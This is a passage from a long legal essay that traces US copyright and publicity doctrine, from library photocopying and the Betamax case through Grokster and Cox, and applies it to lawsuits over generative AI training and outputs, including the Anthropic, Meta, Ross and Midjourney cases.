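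The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, though four senators from both parties raised concerns, mostly about speech. One of them, Ted Cruz, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It had not become law by 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

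### Goodyear's alternative

*Kodak to Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) proposes a way for judges to reach some of the same results without Congress. If the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, it falls within Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims, so a platform that knows about an unlawful deepfake must remove it or risk a lawsuit. Goodyear expects platforms to respond with a notice-and-takedown system like the one for trademarks. He prefers this to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers only intimate images, because victims could sue for themselves and courts already weigh publicity claims against free speech.

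Goodyear also wants courts to stop requiring a commercial use. In Baltimore, a fake recording of an educator shouting racist slurs led to death threats, and the educator nearly lost their job. Nobody was selling anything, so a right limited to commerce would not have helped the educator. Some courts, including California's, ask only whether the defendant gained an "advantage", and Goodyear argues that people who make deepfakes for revenge or sexual gratification usually do gain one. Dropping the commercial requirement would make the right useful to people who aren't famous. It would also let many more claims past the first stage, including claims against critics and satirists, and courts would have to decide which of them the First Amendment bars.

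The two parts of Goodyear's proposal conflict. A victim must describe her right as property to get around Section 230, but to sue over a humiliating fake that sold nothing, she must describe it as a protection of dignity, which makes it look more like the privacy claims that Section 230 blocks. Goodyear notes that courts already disagree about whether the property argument gets around Section 230. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a television presenter sue after a security-camera picture of her appeared in a dating advertisement, though her claim concerned the commercial value of her face. The appeals court that covers California, where many of the largest platforms have their headquarters, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that only federal intellectual property claims escape Section 230. The NO FAKES Act would remove this obstacle for digital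 replicas by creating a federal right and expressly classifying it as intellectual property.

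## Photocopiers and the making of a licensing market

The right of publicity gave people something to license. Publishers wanted a similar income from photocopies of their journals, but first they had to persuade judges that libraries and companies needed a licence to make them. In 1968 a medical publisher sued the US government's libraries and lost. Publishers then helped to set up an office that sold licences, and in 1985 a large group of publishers sued the oil company Texaco and won. Copyright owners now cite the Texaco ruling against companies that train generative models, so it matters why the publishers won.

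### The Gentlemen's Agreement

Libraries copied works for their readers long before Xerox sold its first machine, as the Court of Claims recounted in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973). The Library of Congress let visitors photograph copyrighted books in 1908, and by 1913 it was supplying photostats, which a large camera made directly on paper. In 1935 an association of book publishers and a committee representing libraries put the custom in writing. The Gentlemen's Agreement, as it became known, let a library make a single photographic copy of part of a book or periodical volume for a scholar who stated in writing that it was for research and would replace a loan or a handwritten copy. The agreement discouraged copying a whole book, but librarians generally read it as allowing a whole article.

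The agreement did not bind journal publishers. It lasted because copying was slow and fairly expensive, so scholars had little reason to ask for more than they needed. The Xerox 914 and its successors removed that restraint. A library could now make a hundred thousand copies a year and still comply with the agreement, provided it made only one for each scholar who asked. Publishers hardly complained about library copying until around 1960.

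### Copying at the federal medical libraries

Williams & Wilkins published 37 medical journals with small readerships. The four journals in its lawsuit each had about 3,100 to 7,000 subscriptions, at $12 to $44 a year. The company wanted a royalty on photocopies, but the National Library of Medicine worried that a publisher might later demand five or ten cents a page. The talks failed, and the company sued on 28 February 1968, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM in ’68* (2018).

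The government ran two copying services. The library of the National Institutes of Health bought two copies of each journal and photocopied articles for its own researchers. In 1970 it filled 85,744 requests, copying about 930,000 pages. That year it budgeted $86,000 for photocopying and $85,000 for buying journals. The National Library of Medicine served other libraries, and in 1968 it sent out about 120,000 photocopied articles in place of loans. About 12% of its requests came from private or commercial organisations, particularly drug companies.

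Both libraries normally limited each request to one copy of one article, of no more than about 50 pages. The National Library of Medicine also generally refused requests from outside the government for recent articles in 104 widely available journals, including the four in the suit.

The trial judge ruled for the publisher, but the full Court of Claims reversed him by four votes to three. Judge Oscar Davis, writing for the majority, relied heavily on the lack of evidence of harm. Subscriptions to all four journals had risen substantially between 1958 and 1969, while photocopying boomed. The publisher had never studied how copying affected its sales, and its chairman relied on "general business common sense". Davis thought that without photocopies, researchers would take notes, wait for the library's volume or read less, and few would buy another subscription. In his view, medical research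 would suffer, as the publisher admitted, and the publisher would gain nothing.

The company also claimed that it had lost the royalties the libraries would have paid for a licence. The Court of Claims refused to count these as harm, because the libraries owed royalties only if their copying was unlawful, which was the question before the court. Davis also declined to make fair use depend on whether the owner offered a licence at a reasonable price. The Copyright Act of 1909 did not let judges order an owner to grant a licence, so a publisher that won its case could have refused permission to every private library in the country.

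Davis noted that thirteen other countries had statutes that seemed to allow such copying. He gave the libraries the benefit of the doubt until Congress acted, and hoped his ruling would be only a "holding operation". He expressly left open how the law should treat computer print-outs.

The evidence on harm was weaker than the result suggests. Rising subscriptions don't show how many more the publisher would have sold without photocopying. Its taxable income also fell from $726,000 in 1966 to $451,000 in 1968, though the four journals were a small part of its business. Still, the publisher had to prove harm and had not tried to measure it.

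The Supreme Court split equally in *Williams & Wilkins Co v. United States* (1975), with Harry Blackmun taking no part. The tie let the libraries' victory stand but set no national precedent, so both sides had a reason to bargain in Congress.

### Five copies a year

Congress wrote the four fair use factors into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 and gave libraries a separate exemption in section 108. Under section 108, a library that is open to the public or to outside researchers may make one copy of an article for a reader who wants it for private study, scholarship or research. The copy must become the reader's property, and the library must display a copyright warning. Libraries are also not liable for copies that readers make on unsupervised copiers, provided the machines carry a warning notice.

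The exemption does not cover "systematic" copying. Libraries may still send each other photocopies in place of loans, but not so many that the copies substitute for a subscription. Congress left the number to a commission on new technology, CONTU, which worked out a guideline with publishers, authors and librarians. In one calendar year, a library could request up to five copies of articles published in any one journal within the last five years. The requesting library had to keep the records, since it knew how often it had relied on a journal it did not buy. Congress printed the guideline in a committee report rather than in the statute, so judges don't have to follow it, but librarians widely adopted it.

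A librarian who needed a sixth article could subscribe to the journal or pay for the copy. She could pay through the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which publishers, authors and users of copies had set up in time for the new Act to take effect in January 1978. At first each publisher printed a fee on the first page of an article, and users had to report and pay for every copy, but few companies wanted to keep such records. In the 1980s the CCC began to sell annual licences. A company surveyed its photocopying for a short period, and the CCC used the results to set a single fee for all participating journals.

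This compromise was easy to enforce because it bound libraries and companies, which had addresses, budgets and records. It placed almost no obligations on individual readers. It also did not settle what a company owed if it copied articles for its own staff without buying a licence.

### Texaco's photocopies

In 1985 the American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers of scientific journals sued Texaco, which employed 400 to 500 research scientists. To avoid examining all of them, the parties agreed to choose one at random, and the choice fell on Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer at the company's laboratory in Beacon, New York. The publishers then selected from his files photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*.

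Texaco subscribed to the journal and circulated each issue among its staff. When Chickering saw an article he might want later, he had it photocopied and filed the copy. He never used five of the eight copies.

A trial judge ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed 2–1 in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Chief Judge Jon Newman called the copying "archival" because it gave Chickering his own set of articles without the cost of another subscription. Chickering had added nothing to the articles. They were mainly factual, which helped Texaco, but he had copied each one whole.

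The evidence of lost subscriptions was weak, as it had been in the case against the medical libraries. Texaco would probably have bought only a few more subscriptions if it had stopped photocopying. Newman relied instead on lost licence fees. By then the CCC was selling licences for this kind of copying and other companies were buying them, so the publishers lost income when Texaco copied without a licence. He reasoned that copying without permission is less fair when there is a convenient way to pay. Texaco settled the next year for at least $1 million and took a licence from the CCC.

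Texaco was a business, unlike the medical libraries, and this also counted against it. But the Copyright Clearance Center made the larger difference, because publishers could point to customers who paid for photocopies. Before the Center opened in 1978, they could only describe what such customers might have paid.

### Can a lost licence fee count as harm?

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, calling Newman's reasoning circular. A company needs a licence only if its copying is unlawful. If judges treat the unpaid fee as the harm that makes the copying unlawful, a copyright owner can defeat fair use just by offering a licence. Jacobs added that the market for photocopying licences would not fully develop until judges rejected the fair use defence, so the ruling would help create the market it relied on.

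Newman accepted that judges needed to limit which lost licence fees they counted, because nobody who pleads fair use has paid for a licence. He counted only losses in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". For instance, a critic who quotes a novel in a hostile review does not owe the novelist a fee, because novelists don't normally sell licences for hostile reviews. Newman also pointed out that Congress had encouraged a system for licensing photocopies when it passed the 1976 Act.

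His answer is convincing for journal articles in 1994, because companies were already paying for the same kind of copying, at known prices, through an office that Congress had wanted. It is much less convincing for a new use that nobody pays for because nobody knows whether they have to. A judge who asks whether a market for such a use is "likely to be developed" must predict something that depends on her own decision.

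The same appeals court later limited the Texaco argument in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had printed small pictures of concert posters and tickets in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The court held that this use was transformative, meaning it had a new purpose or character, so the posters' owner could not claim lost licence fees for it. The argument's usefulness against an AI company therefore depends heavily on whether a judge considers training transformative.

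### Copy shops and library prices

Publishers also sued copy shops, which were easier to find than people making their own copies. In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), a federal judge ordered Kinko's to pay $510,000 in damages for selling course packs, bound sets of readings that professors had chosen for their students. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), an appeals court ruled eight to five against an Ann Arbor shop that had sold similar packs without permission, largely because publishers already sold permissions and other shops paid for them. The judges did not decide whether students could have copied the same chapters themselves.

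These rulings did not establish how much photocopying had cost publishers. In a 1985 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Stan Liebowitz found that photocopying had not harmed journal publishers and might have helped them. A subscription is worth more to a library if its readers can copy the articles, so a publisher can recover some of the value of those copies by charging the library more. As copying spread, journals increasingly charged libraries higher prices than individual subscribers.

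Liebowitz's finding supports Davis's doubt that more copying necessarily reduces publishers' income. Libraries did pay more because of the copying, so it wasn't free. Sellers can charge more for copying only if they can tell which buyers will supply many copies. A journal publisher could easily distinguish a university library from a private subscriber, but a bookshop usually can't tell whether a customer will read a novel or use it to train an AI model.

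### Two rulings on generative models

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in the same week on whether AI companies could train on books without permission. Both cases concerned text models, but developers of image generators also depend on the fair use defence.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not claim that Claude had given its users copies of their work. They feared competition from new books that Claude could help people write. Alsup compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also held that copyright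 did not entitle the authors to a market in training licences. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. His concern was what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could help people produce endless new ones, which might reduce sales of existing novels without copying a sentence from them. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren missed this, because no class of children could write so many competing books so easily. The plaintiffs lost because they barely raised the argument and offered no useful evidence for it.

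Dilution is the most original idea in either ruling and the hardest to fit into copyright law, which does not normally protect an author from competitors who write in the same genre. Chhabria answered that the tool these competitors used had copied the author's book during its training. An author would still need to show that AI books had reduced her sales and that the training had contributed to this, which may be harder to prove than what Williams & Wilkins failed to show.

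Both judges refused to count lost training fees, although a similar argument about lost licensing fees had defeated Texaco. Chhabria reasoned, much as Davis and Jacobs had, that the authors could claim those fees only if they already had a right to them.

The Copyright Office had taken a different position a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It thought some training would be fair use and some would not. A university's non-commercial research was likely to qualify. A company that copied large numbers of creative works to make competing material was less likely to, especially if it had obtained them illegally. The Office accepted dilution as a form of harm and thought lost licensing fees should count where licences were available or likely to become so. It recommended letting the licensing market develop before the government intervened. Judges may find the report persuasive,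 but they don't have to follow it.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books. US law lets a copyright owner claim damages for each infringed work without proving a loss, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With nearly half a million books in the case, the company risked a ruinous judgment. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

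Mills treats the settlement as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. It is a good guide to the cost of piracy but a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because under Alsup's ruling a developer could buy a second-hand copy of the same novel for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without owing the author anything.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided a simpler dispute. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. A contractor for Ross used thousands of them to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with several passages from judicial opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. Ross's system learned from these examples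 to find relevant passages. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the system did not write anything new.

On 29 September 2026 Montgomery-Reeves's court upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross had closed five years before it lost the appeal. It blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

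Ross argued that its users never saw Westlaw's headnotes. The judges focused on Ross's product rather than the training, and the product helped lawyers find relevant law, just as Westlaw did. They found the use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Ross could have written its own questions from the roughly ten million judicial opinions it already had, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. It had copied only 0.08% of them, but the judges treated each headnote as a complete work.

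The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had at first left the question of market harm to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license headnotes for AI training, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In 2025 he decided the question himself, finding that Ross had harmed both Westlaw's business and its owner's right to sell data for training, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), found that the ruling gave little explanation of why Ross's copying differed from that in earlier cases, such as the Google book search case, where judges had let companies copy whole works for computers to process.

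The appeals court also counted the market for licensing headnotes to train AI. According to Mills, it found that this market was developing rapidly, and noted that Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own products. It did not think the lack of licences to other companies proved there was no market.

That goes further than the Texaco ruling. Texaco could have bought a licence from the CCC, as other companies did. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross turned to the contractor after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. If the owner is the only user of its material and refuses to license it to a rival, there is little evidence of a licensing market. The owner's stronger complaint is that the rival used the owner's work to take the owner's customers. Thomson Reuters had that complaint too, and Brinsa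 attributes the finding of market harm to that complaint. So the headline on Mills's article, which presents licensing markets as a bar to fair use, overstates the ruling.

The two sides of the wider dispute read the decision differently. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents it as a threat to companies that make generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use. Before the appeal, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had pointed out three differences between Ross's case and those of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes involved little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. The difference in creativity favours novelists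 and photographers, since fair use gives less room to copy imaginative works than factual ones, but the other two favour the AI companies.

The ruling is therefore weak evidence about a general image generator. It would matter more to a company that trained a model on one stock-photo agency's pictures and then sold cheap substitutes to the agency's customers.

### Where the comparison with photocopying fails

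The CCC could sell licences for so many articles because scientists usually transferred their copyrights to publishers, who could then join one scheme. Ownership of other works is much more scattered. Meta considered buying licences for books before it turned to pirated copies, and found that individual authors rather than publishers often held the rights it needed. No organisation negotiated for those authors as a group.

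Licensing pictures is harder still. The developers of the first version of Stable Diffusion trained it on a collection of about 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. At one cent each, licences would have cost $23 million, nearly forty times the $600,000 that Stability AI's founder gave as the cost of the computing. A photographer with a hundred pictures in the collection would have received one dollar, far less than the cost of finding her, confirming that she owned the pictures and sending the payment.

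The European Union has tried to avoid the search for owners. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't reserved the right. For works online, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form. This helps developers, but a photographer can't easily protect pictures that other people have reposted on sites she doesn't control.

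In AI training, the number of copies also doesn't show how much a work is used. Each photocopy gave one more person an article to read, so a publisher could charge by the page, or estimate the number of pages from a survey. A developer may copy a picture a few times during training and then sell billions of images made with the finished model. Most of those images don't reproduce any particular picture, and nobody can reliably calculate how much each picture contributed to them. Several countries avoided counting photocopies by charging a levy on the machines, but someone still had to decide how to divide the money.

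A training licence may not address an illustrator's main worry, which is that clients will use the model instead of hiring her. If she refuses permission and the developer removes her pictures, the model will probably be almost as good, because billions of other pictures remain. A publisher that refused to license photocopies could at least make readers go back to the journal, but an illustrator who refuses to license training gets no such advantage unless a very large number of others refuse too.

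Liebowitz's indirect payments have a similar limit. A news archive or stock-photo agency can put its collection behind a password and charge an AI company more than an ordinary subscriber, much as journals charged libraries more. AI companies have signed such deals with news publishers and photo agencies. In 2024 the CCC added some internal AI uses to the annual licence it sells to companies, but not training a model for the public. Licensing therefore works best for large collections with one owner and controlled access, while an artist whose pictures are already widely available online has much less to sell.

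## The video recorder and the liability of those who make copying tools

Texaco and the copy shops made photocopies themselves, so publishers could sue them. People recorded television programmes at home, where no studio could see them, so two film studios sued the company that made the recorders. The Supreme Court's ruling still largely determines when the maker of a copying tool is liable for what its customers do, and companies that run image generators now rely on it.

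### Universal and Disney against Sony

In 1976, a year after the Betamax reached American shops, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a federal court in California. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), they also sued four retailers, Sony's advertising agency and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths. Griffiths was a client of the studios' law firm, and the studios wanted only his evidence. He owned about 100 tapes and had planned to build a library, but he found this too expensive and was recording over old tapes. He had kept his Universal recordings only because the studios' lawyers asked him to.

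The studios wanted damages, Sony's profits, and an order that would either stop sales of the Betamax or make Sony disable the machine's recording of copyrighted broadcasts. MCA, which owned Universal, was developing a videodisc player that could play films but not record them, so it had a second reason to oppose the Betamax.

The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. He held that recording free broadcasts at home was fair use, and that Sony would not have been liable even if it wasn't. He reasoned that anyone who sells a typewriter, camera or photocopier contributes in some sense to the infringements its buyers commit, and that commerce would suffer if that were enough for liability.

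The appeals court reversed the trial judge in 1981. It thought the Betamax had no substantial lawful use, because people bought it mainly to record copyrighted programmes. It held Sony liable and told the judge to work out a remedy. The Supreme Court heard the case in January 1983, did not decide it that term, heard it again in October, and ruled for Sony by five votes to four on 17 January 1984. The electronics industry has treated the resulting rule as its foundation, but the justices' papers later showed that the case nearly went the other way. Harry Blackmun, who wrote the dissent, had first expected to write for a majority.

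### Recording a programme to watch it later

The Court first had to decide whether Betamax owners were breaking the law. Both sides had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and both found that most used the machine mainly for *time-shifting*, which meant recording a programme, watching it once and then erasing it.

| Finding | Survey |
|---|---|
| 75.4% of owners used the machine for time-shifting at least half the time | Studios |
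| 55.8% had ten or fewer cassettes | Studios |
| 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed | Sony |
| 70.4% of the programmes watched in the past month had had only one viewing | Sony |
| 81.9% watched as much regular television as before, or more | Sony |
| 83.2% went to the cinema as often as before | Sony |

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that time-shifting was fair use because it was private and non-commercial, and the viewer could have watched the same programme free when the station broadcast it. The studios' experts had predicted losses, but the trial judge had found no likely harm. Time-shifting might even enlarge a programme's audience.

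The surveys gave weaker evidence about other kinds of recording. Over 40% of the owners in the studios' survey had more than ten cassettes, which suggests that many kept some of their recordings. The people surveyed were also early buyers of an expensive machine, and might not have behaved like the millions who bought one later. The trial did not cover tapes lent to friends or recordings from cable and pay television. The ruling therefore didn't make all home taping lawful, although people often remember it that way.

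Blackmun, joined by three other justices, argued in his dissent in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* that Congress had written the 1976 Copyright Act to cover both old and new technologies. He thought that someone who copies a whole programme merely to watch it has a weak claim to fair use, and that the studios needed to show only potential harm. Stevens thought judges should be cautious about extending copyright to a problem Congress had not clearly addressed.

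### Selling a machine with lawful uses

For the second holding, which concerned Sony, Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce even if some buyers use it to infringe a patent. He held that a seller of copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringements if the equipment has legitimate uses, and that it need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

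The Supreme Court let Sony keep selling the Betamax because time-shifting was fair use and because many copyright owners did not object to it. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not mind people recording their games at home, and sport made up 7.3% of Betamax use. Universal and Disney had no right to keep the machine from people who used it with other owners' permission.

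The first holding protects a viewer who records a broadcast to watch later, and the second protects the manufacturer even when a buyer uses the machine unlawfully, such as to sell copies of a film. Stevens did not say what share of lawful use was substantial, and the word "capable" meant that a manufacturer could point to uses that buyers had not yet taken up. This helped makers of new machines, because a machine's best uses are often unknown when it goes on sale. The second holding also left studios to find and sue infringing customers, which was practical against a commercial pirate but not against households.

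### Valenti's forecast

While Sony's appeal was pending, the studios also went to Congress. On 12 April 1982, Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was to film producers and the public as "the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". He wanted a charge on recorders and blank tapes. The comparison was absurd, but he had a plausible argument: studios sold their films to television after the cinema run, advertisers paid for the broadcasts, and viewers with a recorder could skip the advertisements.

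The video recorder, which Valenti had opposed, made possible a home video business that by 1990 was bringing the big studios more money than cinemas were. Most of this money came from prerecorded cassettes, which the studios sold to rental shops and later to the public.

This story, which people often tell to cast doubt on today's warnings about AI, is weaker evidence than they suppose. The studios profited from selling cassettes, but Valenti had complained about home recording. Cassette sales could grow even if home recording cost the studios money, and nobody knows what they would have earned without it. The boom also does not show that Valenti's proposal would have done harm, since a modest charge might not have stopped people from buying recorders.

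Other industries' fears proved more accurate. Revenue from recorded music in the United States fell by more than half in the fifteen years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, though file sharing was only one cause. The film studios recovered because the video recorder created demand for another product they could sell. An AI forecast should therefore be judged partly by whether the people it concerns have such a product. Disney may have one, since it can license its characters to AI companies, but a freelance illustrator who has lost clients may not.

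### Inducement and the Grokster case

Courts later had to decide whether the *Sony* rule covered file-sharing software. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The companies stored none of the files, and some of the sharing was lawful. Film and music companies offered evidence that about 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Lower courts nonetheless held that *Sony* protected the software.

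In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the *Sony* rule does not protect a company that deliberately encourages infringement, for example by advertising an unlawful use or teaching people how to do it. Such a company is liable for the resulting infringement under a theory called *inducement*, however many lawful uses its product has. The file-sharing companies in the case had courted Napster's former users, made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and sold advertising that brought in more money the more people used the software. The Court added that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

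The justices did not settle whether a lawful share of about 10% was "substantial". Three thought the companies hadn't shown enough lawful use, three thought they had, and three expressed no view.

Grokster shut down that November. The inducement rule was a sensible addition, because the companies' own conduct showed that they wanted their users to infringe. But a company that depends just as heavily on infringement can reduce its risk by keeping evidence of that intent out of its advertisements and internal messages.

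### How Cox narrowed contributory liability

Twenty-one years later the Court heard a case in which a Sony company was a plaintiff rather than the defendant. Sony Music and other record companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) recounts that a firm working for the record companies traced illegally shared music to particular connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

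Cox sent warnings and suspended connections, and subscribers could lose their service after thirteen notices. During the period at issue, it ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement, but for hundreds of thousands over unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion.

The record companies had used two theories of secondary liability against Cox. *Vicarious liability* applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, such as the owner of a dance hall where a band plays songs without a licence. *Contributory liability* applies to someone who helps or encourages the infringer. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, according to the Congressional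 Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The court upheld the contributory claim on the ground that Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. Thomas held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, not merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

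Thomas traced the point about knowledge to *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem had filmed scenes from *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to exhibitors. The Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for the infringing use. "Mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of what a buyer might do would not have been enough.

Lower courts had long used a broader test, which also covered anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority seemingly rejected that test. The ruling soon led *The New York Times* and the *Daily News*, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, to drop claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. In August the judge refused to let them add new theories against Microsoft,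 according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the two-part rule. The Court had expressly said in *Grokster* that *Sony* did not displace other common-law rules of fault, and she thought the majority had excluded them without explaining why.

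She would have asked whether Cox had *aided and abetted* its subscribers, which requires an intention to help them infringe. A court can sometimes infer that intention from knowledge, as in her example of a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone. The record companies could not prove comparable knowledge because, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains, Cox knew which connection had been used but not who had used it. A single connection might serve a whole household or a coffee shop.

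Sotomayor also thought the ruling made part of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act pointless. The Act protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who said a rival provider had cut him off for years of piracy. Thomas replied that the Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

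She has the better reading of *Grokster*. Apart from the Court's reluctance to expand liability that Congress had not written into the statute, Thomas gave little reason for stopping at two categories. But seven justices limited liability with the words "only if", so Arnold & Porter's suggestion that plaintiffs may still try aiding and abetting looks optimistic. Congress is more likely to change the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that lawmakers could define material contribution in the Copyright Act or set out what evidence proves intent.

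### When a user asks for Darth Vader

Disney and Universal invoked these rules against the image generator Midjourney in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed on 11 June. They allege that a subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader or the Minions gets a high-quality, downloadable picture. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) calls it the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. In September, Warner Bros. Discovery made similar claims over Superman, Batman and Bugs Bunny in *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios focus on the pictures users receive, whereas most earlier suits focused on training.

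A studio has to prove that it owns the copyright in a character and that the picture copies protected expression. That is easy for Darth Vader and much harder for a villain who wears black armour. Midjourney could then argue fair use, but the first holding in *Sony* offers it little help. Betamax users recorded programmes that the copyright holders had chosen to broadcast free, whereas Midjourney sells subscriptions and took in $300 million in 2024, according to the complaint.

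If Midjourney, rather than its subscriber, made the picture, it is a *direct* infringer, and a court need not ask what it knew or intended. This explains why the studios put direct infringement first and plead secondary liability only as an alternative, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the copies. They drafted the complaint nine months before *Cox*, but that ruling has made the first claim far more valuable because it does not limit claims of direct infringement.

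Midjourney's best precedent on this point comes from video recording. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company kept its customers' recordings on its own computers, and a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company that streamed broadcasts over the internet was itself performing the programmes, even though its subscribers chose what to watch.

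Midjourney's subscribers do less to determine the copy than the cable company's customers did. Those customers chose which episode to record, while a subscriber types a phrase and leaves nearly every detail to a model that Midjourney built. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* cites an even stronger example from the complaint, in which the prompt "Superhero fight scene," which names no character, allegedly produced the studios' characters.

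The Copyright Office refused to register Allen's whole picture because it thought he supplied ideas while Midjourney supplied the expression. That reasoning supports the same conclusion. Authorship and infringement have different tests, and a person can make an infringing copy without being an author. But it would be odd to find that the subscriber did too little to own the picture yet was the only one who made it.

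### If the subscriber made the copy

The studios would then need secondary liability, which *Cox* has made harder to establish. They can't plausibly say that Midjourney tailored its service to infringement, because people also use it to make many non-infringing images. That argument would be more plausible against a tool sold only for making sexual fakes, though copyright is rarely the victim's main complaint. Against Midjourney, the studios would have to prove inducement.

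The studios' best evidence is probably Midjourney's public "Explore" page. They allege that it displays hundreds or even thousands of infringing pictures, and that Midjourney uses their characters to attract subscribers. The alleged conduct resembles Grokster's courting of Napster users more than Cox's sale of an internet connection. Still, displaying customers' work is not quite the same as inviting people to copy Disney, especially if most of the pictures don't infringe. A jury would want to know who chose the pictures and why.

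The complaint also relies on facts that matter less since *Cox* was decided in March 2026. Both studios had sent letters asking Midjourney to stop. Midjourney told Disney's lawyers only that it was reviewing their letter and never answered Universal. The studios say it could easily have blocked requests for their characters or checked pictures before showing them, as some competitors do. Before *Cox*, these facts might have proved contributory liability in many courts. Now they show knowledge and inaction, which the record companies also proved against Cox.

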